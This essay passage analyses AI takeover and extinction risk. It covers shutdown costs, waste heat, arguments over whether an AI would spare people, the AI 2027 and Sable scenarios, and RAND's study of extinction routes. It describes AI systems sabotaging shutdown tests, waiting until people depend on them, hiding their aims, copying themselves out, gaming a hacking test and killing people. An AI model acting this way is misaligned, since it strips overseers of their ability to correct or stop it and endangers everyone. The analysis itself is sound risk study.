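In a small, isolated population, relatives have children together and genetic variety gradually disappears. The population keeps a share 1 − 1/(2*N*) of its variety each generation, where *N* is the effective population, roughly the number of people who contribute equally to the next generation. An effective population of 50 would keep about 67% after 40 generations, or around 1,000 years, while one of 500 would keep 96%. Ian Franklin proposed these sizes in 1980 as rough minimums, 50 to avoid serious inbreeding in the short run and 500 to keep adapting in the long run. Richard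 Frankham and colleagues argued in 2014 for doubling both. The actual population would have to be several times larger, since children, the old and the childless add little to the effective population.

Researchers have studied almost the same question for interstellar travel. Frédéric Marin and Camille Beluffi (2018) calculated that 98 people could populate a ship for a journey of 6,300 years, if strict rules governed who had children with whom. Cameron Smith (2014) recommended between 14,000 and 44,000, largely because he wanted enough people to recover from a catastrophe on the way. Refugees from a collapse would be unlikely to follow a breeding plan, so the smaller number is a poor guide for them.

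Smaller groups have sometimes survived anyway. In 1790 fewer than 30 people settled on Pitcairn: mutineers from the British ship *Bounty* and the Polynesians who came with them. Ten years later only one of the fifteen men was alive, mainly because they had killed one another. The women and children kept the settlement going, and by 1856 the island had more than 190 inhabitants. If many such groups survived a collapse, some might recover even if most did not.

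Tasmania is a better case for long isolation. Rising seas separated it from mainland Australia roughly 10,000 years ago, and its inhabitants had no outside contact until Europeans arrived. There were probably only a few thousand of them, so a hunter-gatherer population that small can last for some 400 generations, far longer than the definition requires. British colonists did most of the damage to the Tasmanians, through violence and disease, in little more than thirty years after 1803, though the Tasmanians' descendants live on the island today.

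### Did isolation cost the Tasmanians their skills?

Surviving is easier than keeping complicated technology. When Europeans arrived, the Tasmanians had a very simple set of tools. Archaeologists have found that their ancestors made bone tools and ate a lot of fish, but gave up both around 3,000 to 4,000 years ago. The anthropologist Joseph Henrich argued in *Demography and Cultural Evolution* (2004) that the Tasmanians lost skills because their population was too small.

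In his model, everyone tries to copy the most skilled person in the group. Most learners do worse than the person they copy, but a few do better through luck or talent. A large group has more learners and so more chances that someone will improve on the old master. If α is the amount by which a typical copy falls short, β measures how much learners vary and *N* is the number of learners, the average skill changes each generation by

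−α + β(0.577 + ln *N*).

The skill holds steady when *N* equals e^(α/β − 0.577). A skill that is harder to learn has a larger α and needs more people to sustain it:

| α/β | Learners needed to keep the skill |
|---|---|
| 5 | about 80 |
| 7 | about 620 |
| 9 | about 4,550 |

A group that is suddenly cut off may therefore keep its easy skills and gradually lose its hard ones, even if nobody dies.

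Dwight Read objected in *Tasmanian Knowledge and Skill* (2006) that the Tasmanians' tools suited the way they lived, and that across hunter-gatherer societies, environment explains tool complexity better than population size does. Giving up fish need not have been a loss if seals and shellfish provided more food for less work. The Tasmanians also began to visit offshore islands by canoe during the last few thousand years, which counts against a general decline. Krist Vaesen and colleagues add in *Population size does not explain past changes in cultural complexity* (2016) that people in many traditional societies learn mainly from their parents. If they do not seek out the best toolmaker, a larger population does much less to improve their tools.

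Some independent evidence supports Henrich. Michelle Kline and Robert Boyd (2010) compared ten societies in Oceania and found that larger populations had more kinds of fishing tools, and more complex ones. Maxime Derex and colleagues (2013) had groups of two to sixteen people learn to draw a simple arrowhead and a complicated fishing net in a computer game, and the larger groups were better at retaining the ability to draw the net. But ten societies is a small sample, and the game lasted less than a day. Henrich's mechanism is probably real, but the Tasmanian case doesn't establish that it operated there.

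Survivors of a modern collapse would have books, which should slow the decline. But a society run by AI might lose its skills before anything cut it off, because people who never practise a skill have little to pass on. Krzysztof Budzyń and colleagues (2025) studied doctors at four Polish centres that had introduced AI to help find precancerous growths in the bowel. When working without AI, the doctors found growths in 28.4% of examinations before it was introduced and 22.4% afterwards. Their patients or workloads may also have changed, so AI may not explain the whole drop. But the drop took months, while the losses in Tasmania, if they were losses, took thousands of years.

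### The cost of switching AI off

According to the fan-written wiki TV Tropes, the AIs' representative in Simmons's novel tells Gladstone that declaring war on them would be like attacking your car because you had heard about an accident. She replies that her grandfather once shot a car that wouldn't start. Her joke leaves out the terrible part of her decision, that many of her citizens, unlike her grandfather, could not walk home.

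The more work people hand over to AI, the more harm disconnecting it would do. Suppose disconnecting it would kill *C* people and an AI disaster would kill *L*. Let *p* be the probability of that disaster if people leave the AI running, and *s* the chance that disconnecting it would prevent the disaster. Disconnecting saves lives on average if *C* is less than *s* × *p* × *L*, that is, if *p* is greater than *C*/(*sL*).

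Suppose the disaster would kill 100 million people and switching AI off has a 50% chance of preventing it. While AI only helps to run a few services, switching it off might kill 10,000 people, which would be worth it if the probability of disaster were above 0.02%. Once AI runs the food supply and the grid, switching it off might kill 10 million, and the probability would have to be above 20%. If switching it off would kill more than 50 million, it wouldn't be worth it even if the disaster were certain. A government might therefore become less willing to act just as the danger became clearer.

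The answer changes if the feared disaster is extinction. With eight billion lives at stake, a disconnection that killed 10 million people would be worthwhile even if the probability of extinction were only 0.25%. But officials can't measure such a probability to a fraction of a percent, and if they acted on every alarm, they could kill millions of people over a false one. Hesitating would also be dangerous, because an AI that wanted to stay in control could wait while people came to depend on it more.

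People can limit the damage if they prepare early enough. In December 2015 hackers cut off electricity to about 225,000 customers in Ukraine. Workers drove to the substations, closed the switches by hand and restored the power within about six hours. This was possible because the switches still had manual controls and the workers knew how to use them. A country could preserve manual control of its grid, keep paper records of its food stores, and use several unrelated AI systems so that it could shut one down without losing the others.

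All of this costs money every year but helps only in an emergency that may never happen. Moersdorf and colleagues suggest that farms should rely less on industrial inputs, but a commentator in Advanced Science News' *Just how secure is the global food supply?* objects that "farm households respond to economic incentives". Power companies do too, so governments would probably have to require all of them to keep human operators in reserve, or pay for those operators.

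Governments would also have to test whether those operators could cope. Hospitals regularly test their backup generators, and a city could similarly switch off the AI in its grid for an hour every few months while people ran the system. The city would find out what its operators had forgotten how to do, at a time when it could still switch the AI back on. A misaligned AI, however, would have a reason to sabotage those tests, because each failure would make people more reluctant to disconnect it.

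## Deaths as a side effect of AI industry, and what sparing people would cost

An AI that nobody could switch off might kill everyone without wishing to harm them. After a takeover, it might build mines, factories and power plants as fast as it could. This expansion could use up the land, energy and materials that people need to live, or heat the planet until nobody could survive. In Critch and Tsimerman's story, machines outbid people for farmland, but an AI in full control could take the land without buying it.

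*But why would the AI kill us?*, by Nate Soares, argues that an AI wholly indifferent to people would kill them. It could burn living things for energy, and if it surrounded the Sun with solar collectors (a Dyson sphere), Earth would freeze. Soares argues that the AI could harvest both the Sun and living things, as long as each yielded more energy than it took to collect. This is his answer to the common objection that the AI would leave Earth alone because there is so much more energy elsewhere.

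He recalls that burning a square metre of living matter gives about ten times the energy of a day's sunlight on the same area, though he hasn't checked the figure for years. It is roughly right for land, but all life on Earth holds only about as much energy as the sunlight that reaches the planet in a day or two. In his reply to Soares, Paul Christiano calls this a rounding error and considers climate damage from rapid industrial growth a much more plausible danger than the Dyson sphere.

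### How industry could overheat the planet

Almost all the energy that industry uses ends up as heat, which Earth can lose only by radiating it into space. A hotter planet radiates more, so Earth would warm until the heat going out matched the heat coming in. Nachtrieb and Smith (2026), in *AI Hastens Limits to Exponential Growth*, calculate that Earth would reach the boiling point of water once energy use had grown about 22,000-fold (e^10). At 15% growth a year, that would take 67 years.

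The 15% is the recent growth rate of data centres' demand for power, which Nachtrieb and Smith apply to all the energy the world uses. If that rate applied to data centres alone, the same formula would give more than a century. Slower growth would only delay the problem. Balbi and Lingam (2024), in *Waste Heat and Habitability*, find that growth of about 1% a year would make an Earth-like planet uninhabitable within roughly 1,000 years.

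People would die long before the oceans boiled. By the same formula, a thousandfold increase in energy use, or ten doublings, would warm the planet by about 10°C. Solar panels would add less heat, because much of the sunlight they collect would have warmed the ground anyway, but they would take up the land. Earth receives about 8,600 times as much energy in sunlight as is used today, so after 14 doublings industry would need more than all of it.

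Those doublings could come quickly. *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) uses US government tables of what 402 industries buy from one another to estimate how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work. People now consume about four-fifths of what they produce, and many extra factories would be useless without workers to staff them. Robots could build more robots, so an automated economy could reinvest far more and double its output roughly every year, even with the production methods of 2017.

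Binder expects growth to start more slowly, with electricity generation taking about four years to double and another two to double again. If it then doubled every year, ten doublings would take about 14 years. Mineral shortages would probably not stop this, since mining is only about 1% of output. Binder assumes that people own the machines, and thinks that within a decade or so everyone could live like a wealthy American. An AI that ignored people could expand industry just as fast, and would have no reason to stop when the heat became dangerous to people.

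In *The Sun is big, but superintelligences will not spare Earth* (2024), Eliezer Yudkowsky, one of the earliest writers to warn of extinction by AI, argues that an AI would want to grow without limit. He points out that companies train AI to persist with hard problems. During a hacking test, OpenAI's model o1 found that its target had failed to start, so it exploited a flaw in the test system to start the target itself and get the answer from it. Persistence on a test is weak evidence that an AI would want all the Sun's energy. His better argument is that an AI with a hundred goals would want all that energy if more energy always helped with even one of them. In Redwood Research's notes on deaths from a takeover, Ryan Greenblatt allows that some AIs may dislike rapid growth. But if several AIs held power, a single one that wanted rapid growth would be enough to cause it, unless the others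 stopped it.

### The price of keeping people alive

Greenblatt agrees that everyone would die if AIs held effectively all power and had no motive to keep people alive. He argues that a tiny motive could be enough, because sparing people would probably delay the AIs' expansion by less than a month, and very likely by less than a year. He estimates that it would use well under a billionth of the resources the AIs will eventually reach.

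Because the universe is expanding, each year of delay puts a few more galaxies beyond the reach of anything that sets out from Earth. Ord (2020), in *The precipice*, puts the loss at about one part in five billion a year. The AI would therefore lose one part in 60 billion by waiting a month, and one part in a billion by waiting five years.

The cost also depends on what the AI saves. Here are Greenblatt's estimates, with the delays that would cost as much at Ord's rate:

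| What the AI saves | Share of resources lost | Equivalent delay |
|---|---|---|
| Earth, with a livable climate | probably under a billionth | under five years |
| People, in shelters | probably under one part in 60 billion | under a month |
| Digital copies of people | perhaps a trillionth | about two days |

To save the Earth, the AI would have to limit its industry there and do more of its building in space. Putting people in shelters and then ruining the planet outside would take fewer resources. Scanning people's brains and keeping only digital copies would take the fewest, if that is possible at all.

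Shelters would take a large share of an AI industry's power at first, but a small share once the industry had grown. Yudkowsky notes that a human body runs on about 100 watts, so eight billion people need 800 gigawatts. If growing food under lamps wasted 99% of the electricity, feeding everyone would take 80,000 gigawatts. That is about four times the power the world uses today, but less than half a percent of what an industry a thousand times larger would use. An AI could therefore expand at nearly full speed until it could build the shelters, as long as it built them before the heat became deadly.

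### What Soares and Christiano disagree about

Christiano guesses that an AI would gain between a billionth and a trillionth more resources by killing people. A trillionth of what humanity produces in a year is about $100. He says people would spend far more than that on many things, including treating fictional characters well and respecting gods they are fairly sure don't exist. With so few resources at stake, even a very slight preference for keeping people alive would lead an AI to spare them, but an AI that slightly preferred them dead could act on that too.

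Soares replies that his essay is only about what a completely indifferent AI would do. Such an AI would have a reason to kill people even if that freed only a trillionth of its resources, and Christiano's figures don't refute that. Christiano thinks complete indifference is a less likely cause of human extinction than war between AIs, a weak AI's struggle for power, or an AI that wants something incompatible with human survival, such as turning Earth into a giant data centre. Soares thinks it moderately likely that an AI would care a tiny bit about something *like* humans. He expects such an AI to build an improved imitation of humanity, and he counts that as killing the people who exist now.

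So the size of the universe does not settle whether people would survive. Yudkowsky's essay about sunlight argues this against technology enthusiasts who say superintelligences would leave Earth alone because the solar system is so big. Earth receives about 4.5 ten-billionths of the Sun's light, so he compares asking an AI to leave a gap in its Dyson sphere for Earth to asking Bernard Arnault, who had $170 billion, for $77. Arnault could easily afford it, but that is no reason to expect him to pay.

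Readers objected that Arnault has given millions to charity. They also pointed out that people would be asking to keep something they already had, and that Arnault might well pay $77 to save a harmless alien species from extinction. Yudkowsky answers that all this depends on what Arnault wants. He is right that an AI would still need a motive to spare people, even if doing so took few resources. But Greenblatt and Christiano claim only that a weak motive would be enough when so few resources are needed.

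In a question-and-answer session with the podcast Bankless, published as *Transcript*, Yudkowsky also agrees that an AI would spare people if it cared about them even a tiny bit. But he thinks making it care a little is as hard as making it care completely. He compares this to writing a system that behaves like Windows 11 a tiny fraction of the time, which would still require programmers to write all of Windows 11.

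The comparison is fair if people have to give AI this concern deliberately. Christiano thinks it might arise by accident, as human concern for whales did, even though evolution did not select for it. Sparing someone can also require less understanding than serving them. People can avoid stepping on an anthill while knowing almost nothing about ants. But to spare people after ruining the climate, an AI would have to know what they needed and keep supplying it.

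### When a slight concern is not enough

Even an AI that cared a little about people might not use any of its resources to spare them. Someone who likes tea, but likes coffee slightly more, may drink coffee every day and never drink tea. Similarly, an AI might prefer a universe with people to an otherwise identical one without them, yet always find a use for its resources that it liked better than sparing them.

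A commenter on Greenblatt's notes describes an AI that values a human life at 1 unit and a star at 1,000. The commenter thinks this AI would slow down to avoid killing everyone, a loss of eight billion units. With Ord's figure, it probably wouldn't, because each month of delay would put about 17 billion of the roughly 10^21 reachable stars out of reach, a loss of 17 trillion units. The AI would wait only about 20 minutes to save humanity. To accept a month's delay, it would have to value each person at more than two stars.

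Greenblatt's argument therefore works best for an AI that reserves a share of whatever it has for its minor concerns, as some people give 1% of their income to charity however rich they become. Most people wouldn't exterminate a village to gain a galaxy. It is reasonable to hope an AI would be similar, but it might instead value each extra star as much as the last, and nobody knows which is more likely.

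An impatient AI would give up far more by sparing people. If an AI valued everything 1% less for each year it had to wait, a month's delay would reduce the value of its future by about one part in 1,200, 50 million times Ord's figure. Greenblatt answers that most impatient AIs would have less reason to seize power and more reason to accept a deal with people. This is convincing for an AI that wants everything this week, but a discount of only 1% a year would hardly deter an AI from a takeover, and that AI would need to care much more about people than a patient one would to spare them.

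Rivalry between AIs has a similar effect. Suppose two AIs have equal industries that double every year. If one pauses for a month, it ends up about 6% smaller than its rival. If the industries double every month instead, the one that pauses ends up half the size of its rival. The two could agree to pause together and lose almost nothing, but they might not trust each other. They might also agree to divide the universe between them and leave people out of the bargain, as a commenter on Soares's essay suggests.

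An AI might also never act on its smallest priorities. Most builders would give up a penny to save a rare beetle, but few search a site for beetles before they dig. Greenblatt notes that human organisations are bad at pursuing tiny aims unrelated to their main work, even when those aims take few resources. He thinks it possible but unlikely that AIs would neglect people in this way, since AIs running a vast industry might be better at pursuing such aims. People would also be harder to overlook than beetles, because there are eight billion of them.

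### Why an AI might care slightly

The simplest reason for hope is that training might give AI systems some concern for people. They learn from human writing, much of which treats human lives as important, and companies reward them for being considerate. Christiano adds that preferences seem to form in messy ways, so there are many ways for an AI to end up caring a little about the civilisation that made it.

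The same messiness could lead an AI to care about people in a way they would not want. In *Niceness is unnatural*, Soares argues that human kindness is full of detail, and that a very different mind would fill in those details differently, probably producing something people wouldn't recognise as kindness. A commenter on Greenblatt's notes imagines an AI that keeps crude simulated humans who praise its work all day. Commenters on Yudkowsky's essay worry that a slight but distorted concern for people could lead to something worse than death.

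An AI might also keep people alive, or store copies of them, in case it met aliens who cared about humans and would trade for them. One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that an AI known to have killed its creators would find it harder to win the trust of other powerful AIs. Another replies that an AI would see people as something like rocks, incapable of negotiating, so other AIs might not regard killing them as a breach of trust.

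A stranger proposal is acausal trade, in which two parties who can never communicate help each other because each predicts that the other will do the same. Suppose humans or aliens elsewhere kept control of their own AI and wanted to help the people who had not. They could create simulated AIs that wrongly believed they had defeated humanity, and reward those that behaved kindly. An AI that couldn't tell whether it was in such a simulation would then have a small reason to be kind. Soares says a related theory, about cooperation between distant agents who reason alike, has seemed like "mumbojumbo" whenever he has looked at it closely.

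Of these reasons, traces of training require the fewest assumptions, though the politeness of today's chatbots is weak evidence about the aims of a later AI that has redesigned itself. Trade with aliens requires aliens within reach who care about humans in particular, and acausal trade also requires the AI to accept a disputed theory of rational choice. Greenblatt still thinks an AI would more likely than not have some small motive to keep people alive.

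Trade has one advantage over kindness as a reason to spare people, because the AI would receive the kind of resources it was giving up. Even an AI that values every star would accept a month's delay for a 1% chance of receiving more than about one part in 600 million of everything it could reach. But a buyer might be satisfied with digital copies of people, and then the AI would have no reason to provide shelters.

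### Would people in shelters still have a civilisation?

Some of the people in shelters could keep a complex society going, with schools, clinics, elected councils and trade between shelters. Others might live like the people in Forster's story, alone in rooms where machines bring them everything. Neither society would have collapsed by the UBC definition, because both would still meet people's basic needs, at least if the machines' work counts as the society's own. The second would probably have collapsed by Tainter's definition, since hardly anyone would have a specialised job or anything to trade. Even the first society would be disempowered, because the AI would control its air supply.

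One commenter on Yudkowsky's essay argues that even if AIs respected human property, people would be pets at best, perhaps very free in their private lives but with no influence over where civilisation went. Another replies that being a happy pet is better than being dead. Most people would probably agree, but they might still reasonably regard becoming pets as the end of their civilisation.

The AI might not shelter everyone. If it cared about the people now alive, it would have to save all eight billion. If it only wanted the species to continue, or had a buyer who did, a few tens of thousands might be enough, judging by Cameron Smith's estimate of the population a starship would need. Almost everyone could then die without humanity becoming extinct.

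Digital copies also raise the question of whether the people copied have survived. Greenblatt counts copying as death unless the person agrees to it or would accept it on reflection. If an AI kept the copies running, they could work, trade and govern themselves, so they might have a civilisation. If it only stored them, they could do none of these things, and human civilisation would have ended when the last living people died.

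## Deliberate extinction: motive and means

An AI that ruins the planet because it is indifferent to people has no reason to hunt down the survivors, but one that set out to kill everyone would have to find them all. Such an AI would need both a reason to want every human dead and the ability to kill them, and it could have either without the other.

### Why an AI might want everyone dead

An AI might kill people because they could switch it off or build a rival, or because they were in its way. Or training might have left it with a hatred of people, or with an aim that their deaths would serve.

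Removing a threat can explain violence during a struggle for power, but it rarely explains killing everyone. A few hundred chip engineers might help build a rival, but a reindeer herder could not. To justify killing the herder, the AI would have to worry about what the herder's descendants might build in a thousand years, although it would have had all that time to get stronger.

Removing an obstacle doesn't usually require extermination. A road builder, for example, only has to clear badgers from the route. An AI that wanted all the land on Earth could still move people into shelters, so it would kill them only if it cared too little about them to make even that small effort.

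An AI would value the death of the last human for its own sake only if it hated people or had a distorted aim. A distorted aim need not involve ill will. For example, an AI might prefer flattering imitations of people to real ones.

There is some evidence that training can produce hostility by accident. Jan Betley and colleagues, in *Emergent Misalignment* (2025), trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of code with undisclosed security flaws. None of the examples was about harming humanity. Yet when the researchers asked the model unrelated questions, about 20% of its answers were harmful or hostile, and in some it declared that AI should enslave humans. The model only produced text, and it may have been imitating a villain rather than forming a plan. But the experiment makes it harder to dismiss the idea of a machine that hates humans as fiction.

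A person could also supply the motive. In April 2023 an anonymous user instructed an AI agent called ChaosGPT to destroy humanity. It searched the web for powerful weapons, posted threats on Twitter and got no further. Under Critch and Tsimerman's taxonomy, a successful attempt would count as killing by an individual, because a human intended it.

### The robots who killed the wrong man

Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.* (1920), which introduced the word "robot", has elements of all three motives. Its robots, artificial workers made of flesh and blood, do nearly all the world's work, and people have stopped having children. In a manifesto, the robots call man an enemy and a parasite. They order one another to kill every man and woman, preserve the factories, railways and mines, and then go back to work.

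Years later, the robots give other explanations. One says that people gave them weapons, so they had to become the masters. Another, Damon, says that anyone who wants to be like people must kill and dominate, and recommends reading the history books. His answer is satire aimed at humanity, but it also describes how a machine could acquire a murderous aim by imitation. The leader of the revolt is one of the robots that Dr Gall, a scientist at the factory, had altered to be more like humans.

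The managers of the robot factory think they can bargain with the only written formula for making robots. At first they plan to sail away with it and wait for the robots to come begging. When the robots surround them, they decide to trade it for their lives. Then they learn that Helena, the general manager's wife, burned both copies that morning to stop robot production. Gall, who used to prepare the two crucial ingredients, says that he would need years of experiments to work out the formula again and might fail.

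The robots kill Gall with the others. They spare only Alquist, a builder, because he works with his hands as they do. By the last act their machines produce nothing but lumps of flesh, and they have searched the world by ship for people and found none. The robot government offers Alquist any price for the secret of making robots, but he never knew it.

If the robots had known what Gall could do, they would presumably have spared him too, at least until he had taught them. The play therefore gives only limited support to the hope that AI would keep people alive because it needed them. That need protects people only if the AI knows whom it needs, and only until it can replace them. Čapek saves his robots by having two of them fall in love, like a new Adam and Eve, but an AI running in data centres would need another way to keep itself going.

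### Peace first, then killing

In the "race" ending of *AI 2027* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and colleagues, 2025), the AI avoids the robots' mistake by waiting until machines can do everything it needs people for. The scenario's writers include Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, and the blogger Scott Alexander.

A fictional company, OpenBrain, trains an AI to be helpful, harmless and honest, and at first this works. It then trains the AI intensively to complete long, difficult tasks, which gradually distorts what the AI learned before. The AI stops counting convenient falsehoods as lies. It also gets into the habit of collecting information and resources, at first to help its users, but eventually because it wants these things for their own sake. Its successor, Agent-4, wants to do research, gain influence and avoid being shut down. It cares about human preferences about as much as most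 humans care about insects' preferences.

OpenBrain's researchers notice warning signs, but a Chinese competitor is only two months behind, and an oversight committee votes 6–4 to keep using Agent-4. Agent-4 then designs Agent-5 to make the world safe for Agent-4. By the end of 2027 Agent-5 could attempt a coup, but people might still be able to shut it down, so it makes itself useful and waits. In 2029 Agent-5 and its Chinese rival agree to merge their interests in a new AI, Consensus-1, which both governments believe will serve everyone.

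At first, most diseases become curable, poverty ends, and people who no longer have real work receive a luxurious income. Then, in 2030, the robot economy runs out of space. Consensus-1 easily gets permission to build in areas where people live, and expands around them for about three months. Eventually it decides they are too much in the way and kills nearly everyone with biological weapons. Drones kill the few survivors, and robots scan the victims' brains and store the copies.

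AI 2027 gives a reasonable explanation for the delay. Consensus-1 becomes more certain to win as it gains power, so it has good reason to behave well in the meantime. The people in the story grow more trusting with every quiet week, but they shouldn't, because good behaviour is no evidence of loyalty if a treacherous AI would behave exactly like a loyal one until it was ready. Even if a treacherous AI had a 10% chance each year of giving itself away, people who started with a 20% suspicion of treachery should still have a suspicion of about 15% after three quiet years.

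The killing itself is less convincing. By 2030 people cannot threaten Consensus-1, and most of them would not resist it. If Ryan Greenblatt is right that sparing people would probably delay an AI by less than a month, the AI has almost nothing to gain by killing them. The ending therefore depends on the assumption that training left the AI with practically no concern for people, which is possible but does not follow from its desire to grow.

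The final pages also hint at a distorted aim. The AI breeds humanlike creatures, related to humans as corgis are to wolves, that sit in imitation offices and excitedly approve of everything, because this satisfies some of Agent-4's drives. They make the extermination easier to understand, since an AI that wanted approval would have found a more reliable source of it than humans.

### Criticism and revision of *AI 2027*

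Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, argued in *My response to AI 2027* (2025) that the scenario greatly increases the AI's powers while leaving people's defences roughly unchanged. He thinks a world that could cure cancer and ageing should also be very good at detecting and stopping new diseases.

Within the story, the obvious answer to Buterin is that Consensus-1 would have designed those defences and would be running them. His objection is much stronger if people keep some defences that no single AI controls. A civilisation that had entrusted its hospitals, laboratories and air filters to one system would have given up most of this protection.

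Other critics disputed the dates. A physicist who blogs as titotal argued in June 2025 that the forecasting model behind them was badly built. Eli Lifland, a co-author of the scenario, accepted some of the criticisms but defended the general approach. In November 2025 *AI 2027* added a note explaining that 2027 had been its authors' most likely year for the arrival of human-level AI, and that their median estimates were somewhat later.

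The AI Futures Project also checked its early predictions in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) and found that measurable progress was running at about 65% of the scenario's pace. If the whole scenario slowed to that pace, the five years from mid-2025 to the killing in mid-2030 would take 7.7 years, ending in early 2033. The group's *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), published in August, moved its forecasts a little earlier.

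These revisions affect when such an AI might arrive, not what it would do. An accurate forecast of computing power in 2025 would not confirm the prediction of a mass murder in 2030. *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?*, a variant from the AI Futures Project dated January 2026, changes more of the plot by giving OpenBrain two strong American competitors, each only a month behind. Such rivalry could give an AI more reason to hurry than Consensus-1 has, which stays at peace with people partly because it has nobody else to fear.

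*AI 2040*, the AI Futures Project's next major scenario, describes what the group thinks governments should do. In the scenario, superintelligence would have arrived in 2030, but the United States and China act to delay it by ten years.

### Sable

In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (September 2025), Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares mainly argue that companies grow AI systems by training them instead of designing their aims, and so cannot choose what the systems will want. Evolution "trained" humans to seek food rich in energy, but humans invented sweeteners that contain almost no energy. Similarly, an AI trained to delight its users might end up preferring synthetic conversation partners to real people. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that a superhuman AI would want strange things, hardly any of which would require living humans, and that it would be able to get them.

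The middle part of the book is a story about an AI called Sable. A company named Galvanic has it work on a large collection of maths problems. Sable reasons in numbers that its makers can't read, and it arranges its thinking so that further training won't change its aims. Then it copies itself to computers outside the company and starts acquiring money and human helpers.

Sable still needs people to generate its electricity and make its chips, so it can't kill everyone yet. Instead it causes a pandemic that gives people cancer. The survivors give AI more and more computing power in the hope of finding treatments, and they build robots to replace the workers who have died. Once the machines can maintain themselves, Sable no longer needs people, and the rest die as it remakes the planet.

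According to The Spectator's *The end is nigh*, the AI Sable targets AI researchers first, which suggests that it is removing a threat. The later deaths have more to do with clearing an obstacle, and neither motive requires Sable to hate anyone. Sable makes people dependent on AI through disaster, rather than through prosperity as in *AI 2027*, so most people have reason to be grateful to it even while it is killing them.

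Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu complain in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* offers vague theory, parables and an invented AI, Sable, where readers would expect evidence. The Spectator's reviewer also found the argument urgent but poorly developed. Scott Alexander's *Book Review*, by contrast, treats the Sable story as an example with suitable caveats, since nobody can know how such a disaster would unfold. AI in Context, which made a video retelling the story, adds in *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* that Sable has several abilities that the best current models lack but could plausibly gain within a few years.

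Yudkowsky and Soares argue that the outcome is easier to predict than the steps leading to it. Anyone can predict that a top chess program will beat an amateur without knowing which moves it will play. By this reasoning, finding a flaw in Sable's plan doesn't weaken the prediction, because a real superintelligence would think of a better plan.

That is a fair answer to complaints about the plot, but the chess comparison assumes that an AI would have both a motive and the means to kill people. A chess program tries to checkmate its opponent because its programmers gave it that aim, which is no reason to think an AI would try to kill people. Chess players also start with equal pieces. Even the best program will lose to a good player if it starts without its queen and both rooks, and an AI with no robots, factories or power stations may be at a similar disadvantage. In a society run by AI, though,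 the AI would already control most of these.

A review in Lawfare, an online publication about law and security, says the book leaves three questions unsettled: how hard it is to align AI, whether a misaligned AI would succeed in overthrowing humanity, and what will happen before anyone builds a superhuman one. The evolutionary argument bears mainly on alignment, and it is suggestive at best. Unlike evolution, developers can try to examine a system's aims and retrain it if they have gone wrong, though a system like Sable would be hiding its aims from them.

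### RAND's attempt to find a way to kill everyone

Whatever its motive, an AI would need some means of extermination. Michael Vermeer, Emily Lathrop and Alvin Moon examined this in *On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a report from RAND, an American research organisation known for its work on nuclear strategy. They asked only whether an AI could kill everyone, leaving aside whether it would try.

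In Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*, Vermeer explains that his team began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is "conclusively an extinction threat to humanity". They expected people to be too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered for AI to kill them all. One convincing scenario would refute the hypothesis, so they looked for one in nuclear war, engineered disease and deliberate heating of the climate.

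Nuclear war came closest to supporting the hypothesis. The researchers considered three scenarios, in which a government gives AI a part in launch decisions, an AI deceives leaders into launching weapons, or an AI takes control of the weapons itself. They think some people would probably survive even if an AI fired all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads, because there are too few to hit everyone or make all farmland radioactive. The fires would also put less ash into the air than the meteor that killed the dinosaurs.

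This finding is only about extinction and doesn't rule out an enormous number of deaths. Lili Xia and colleagues (2022) estimated that a full-scale nuclear war between the United States and Russia could kill more than five billion people, mostly through hunger as smoke blocked sunlight.

Vermeer and his co-authors considered pandemics a plausible extinction threat. They thought someone could probably design a combination of diseases that would kill nearly everyone infected, and that AI could help spread them quickly around the world. But communities would isolate themselves once they understood the danger, and the AI would then have to reach them in some other way. The researchers say they could not determine whether extinction was likely in this scenario, but "cannot rule out the possibility", in a passage quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

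Ordinary global warming would not kill everyone, because people could move towards the poles. Certain industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide does and stay in the air for centuries or longer. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them could make the whole Earth uninhabitable. The RAND report calls this a "true extinction threat" and says it might refute the report's hypothesis, but does not make clear what AI would contribute.

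Producing that much gas in secret would be very difficult. It would weigh less than the plastic the world makes in a year, but the plastics industry is conspicuous. Scientists also monitor the air. In 2018 Stephen Montzka and colleagues reported that measurements at remote stations had revealed an increase of about 13,000 tonnes a year in emissions of CFC-11, a gas whose production governments had banned. If an AI stockpiled 300 million tonnes and only 1% leaked, the leak would be more than 200 times as large.

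This protection works only if people can act on what they discover. If they had already lost control of the AI that ran their chemical plants, they might measure the gas accurately and still be unable to stop its production. RAND's doubts about the role of AI therefore apply much less to a civilisation that AI already runs.

### What 99.99% leaves behind

Vermeer points out that a disease which killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive. With a world population of about 8.2 billion, the survivors would number 8,200,000,000 × 0.0001 = 820,000. Each additional nine leaves a tenth as many:

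| Share of people who die | Survivors |
|---|---|
| 99% | 82 million |
| 99.9% | 8.2 million |
| 99.99% | 820,000 |
| 99.999% | 82,000 |
| 99.9999% | 8,200 |

Vermeer thinks a few thousand people could eventually revive the species. If so, even a catastrophe that spared only one person in a million might not end it.

The calculation assumes that everyone catches the disease. If a share *i* of the population catches it and a share *f* of them die, the share who survive is 1 − *i* × *f*. If 1% of people avoid infection, at least 82 million survive, however deadly the disease is. Isolated communities therefore affect the number of survivors more than small differences in a death rate already close to 100%. During the influenza pandemic of 1918, Western Samoa admitted a ship with sick passengers and lost about a fifth of its people. Neighbouring American Samoa enforced a strict quarantine and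 recorded no deaths from influenza.

Whether humanity recovered would also depend on where the survivors lived. If 820,000 people survived because of lucky biology, they would be scattered at random, and a town of 20,000 would have about two of them. Many would be children or would depend on medicines that nobody was making any more. The same number on a few well-supplied islands would have families, farms and doctors.

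The survival of 820,000 people would be reassuring only if the attack was over, and an AI that wanted extinction would keep attacking both groups. The RAND researchers note that a capable attacker could combine several methods, and that a small surviving population would be more vulnerable to the next natural catastrophe.

### Four requirements

Vermeer and his colleagues concluded that an AI could exterminate humanity only if it had all of the following:

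- the objective of causing extinction;
- control of the physical systems that create the threat, such as weapons or chemical plants;
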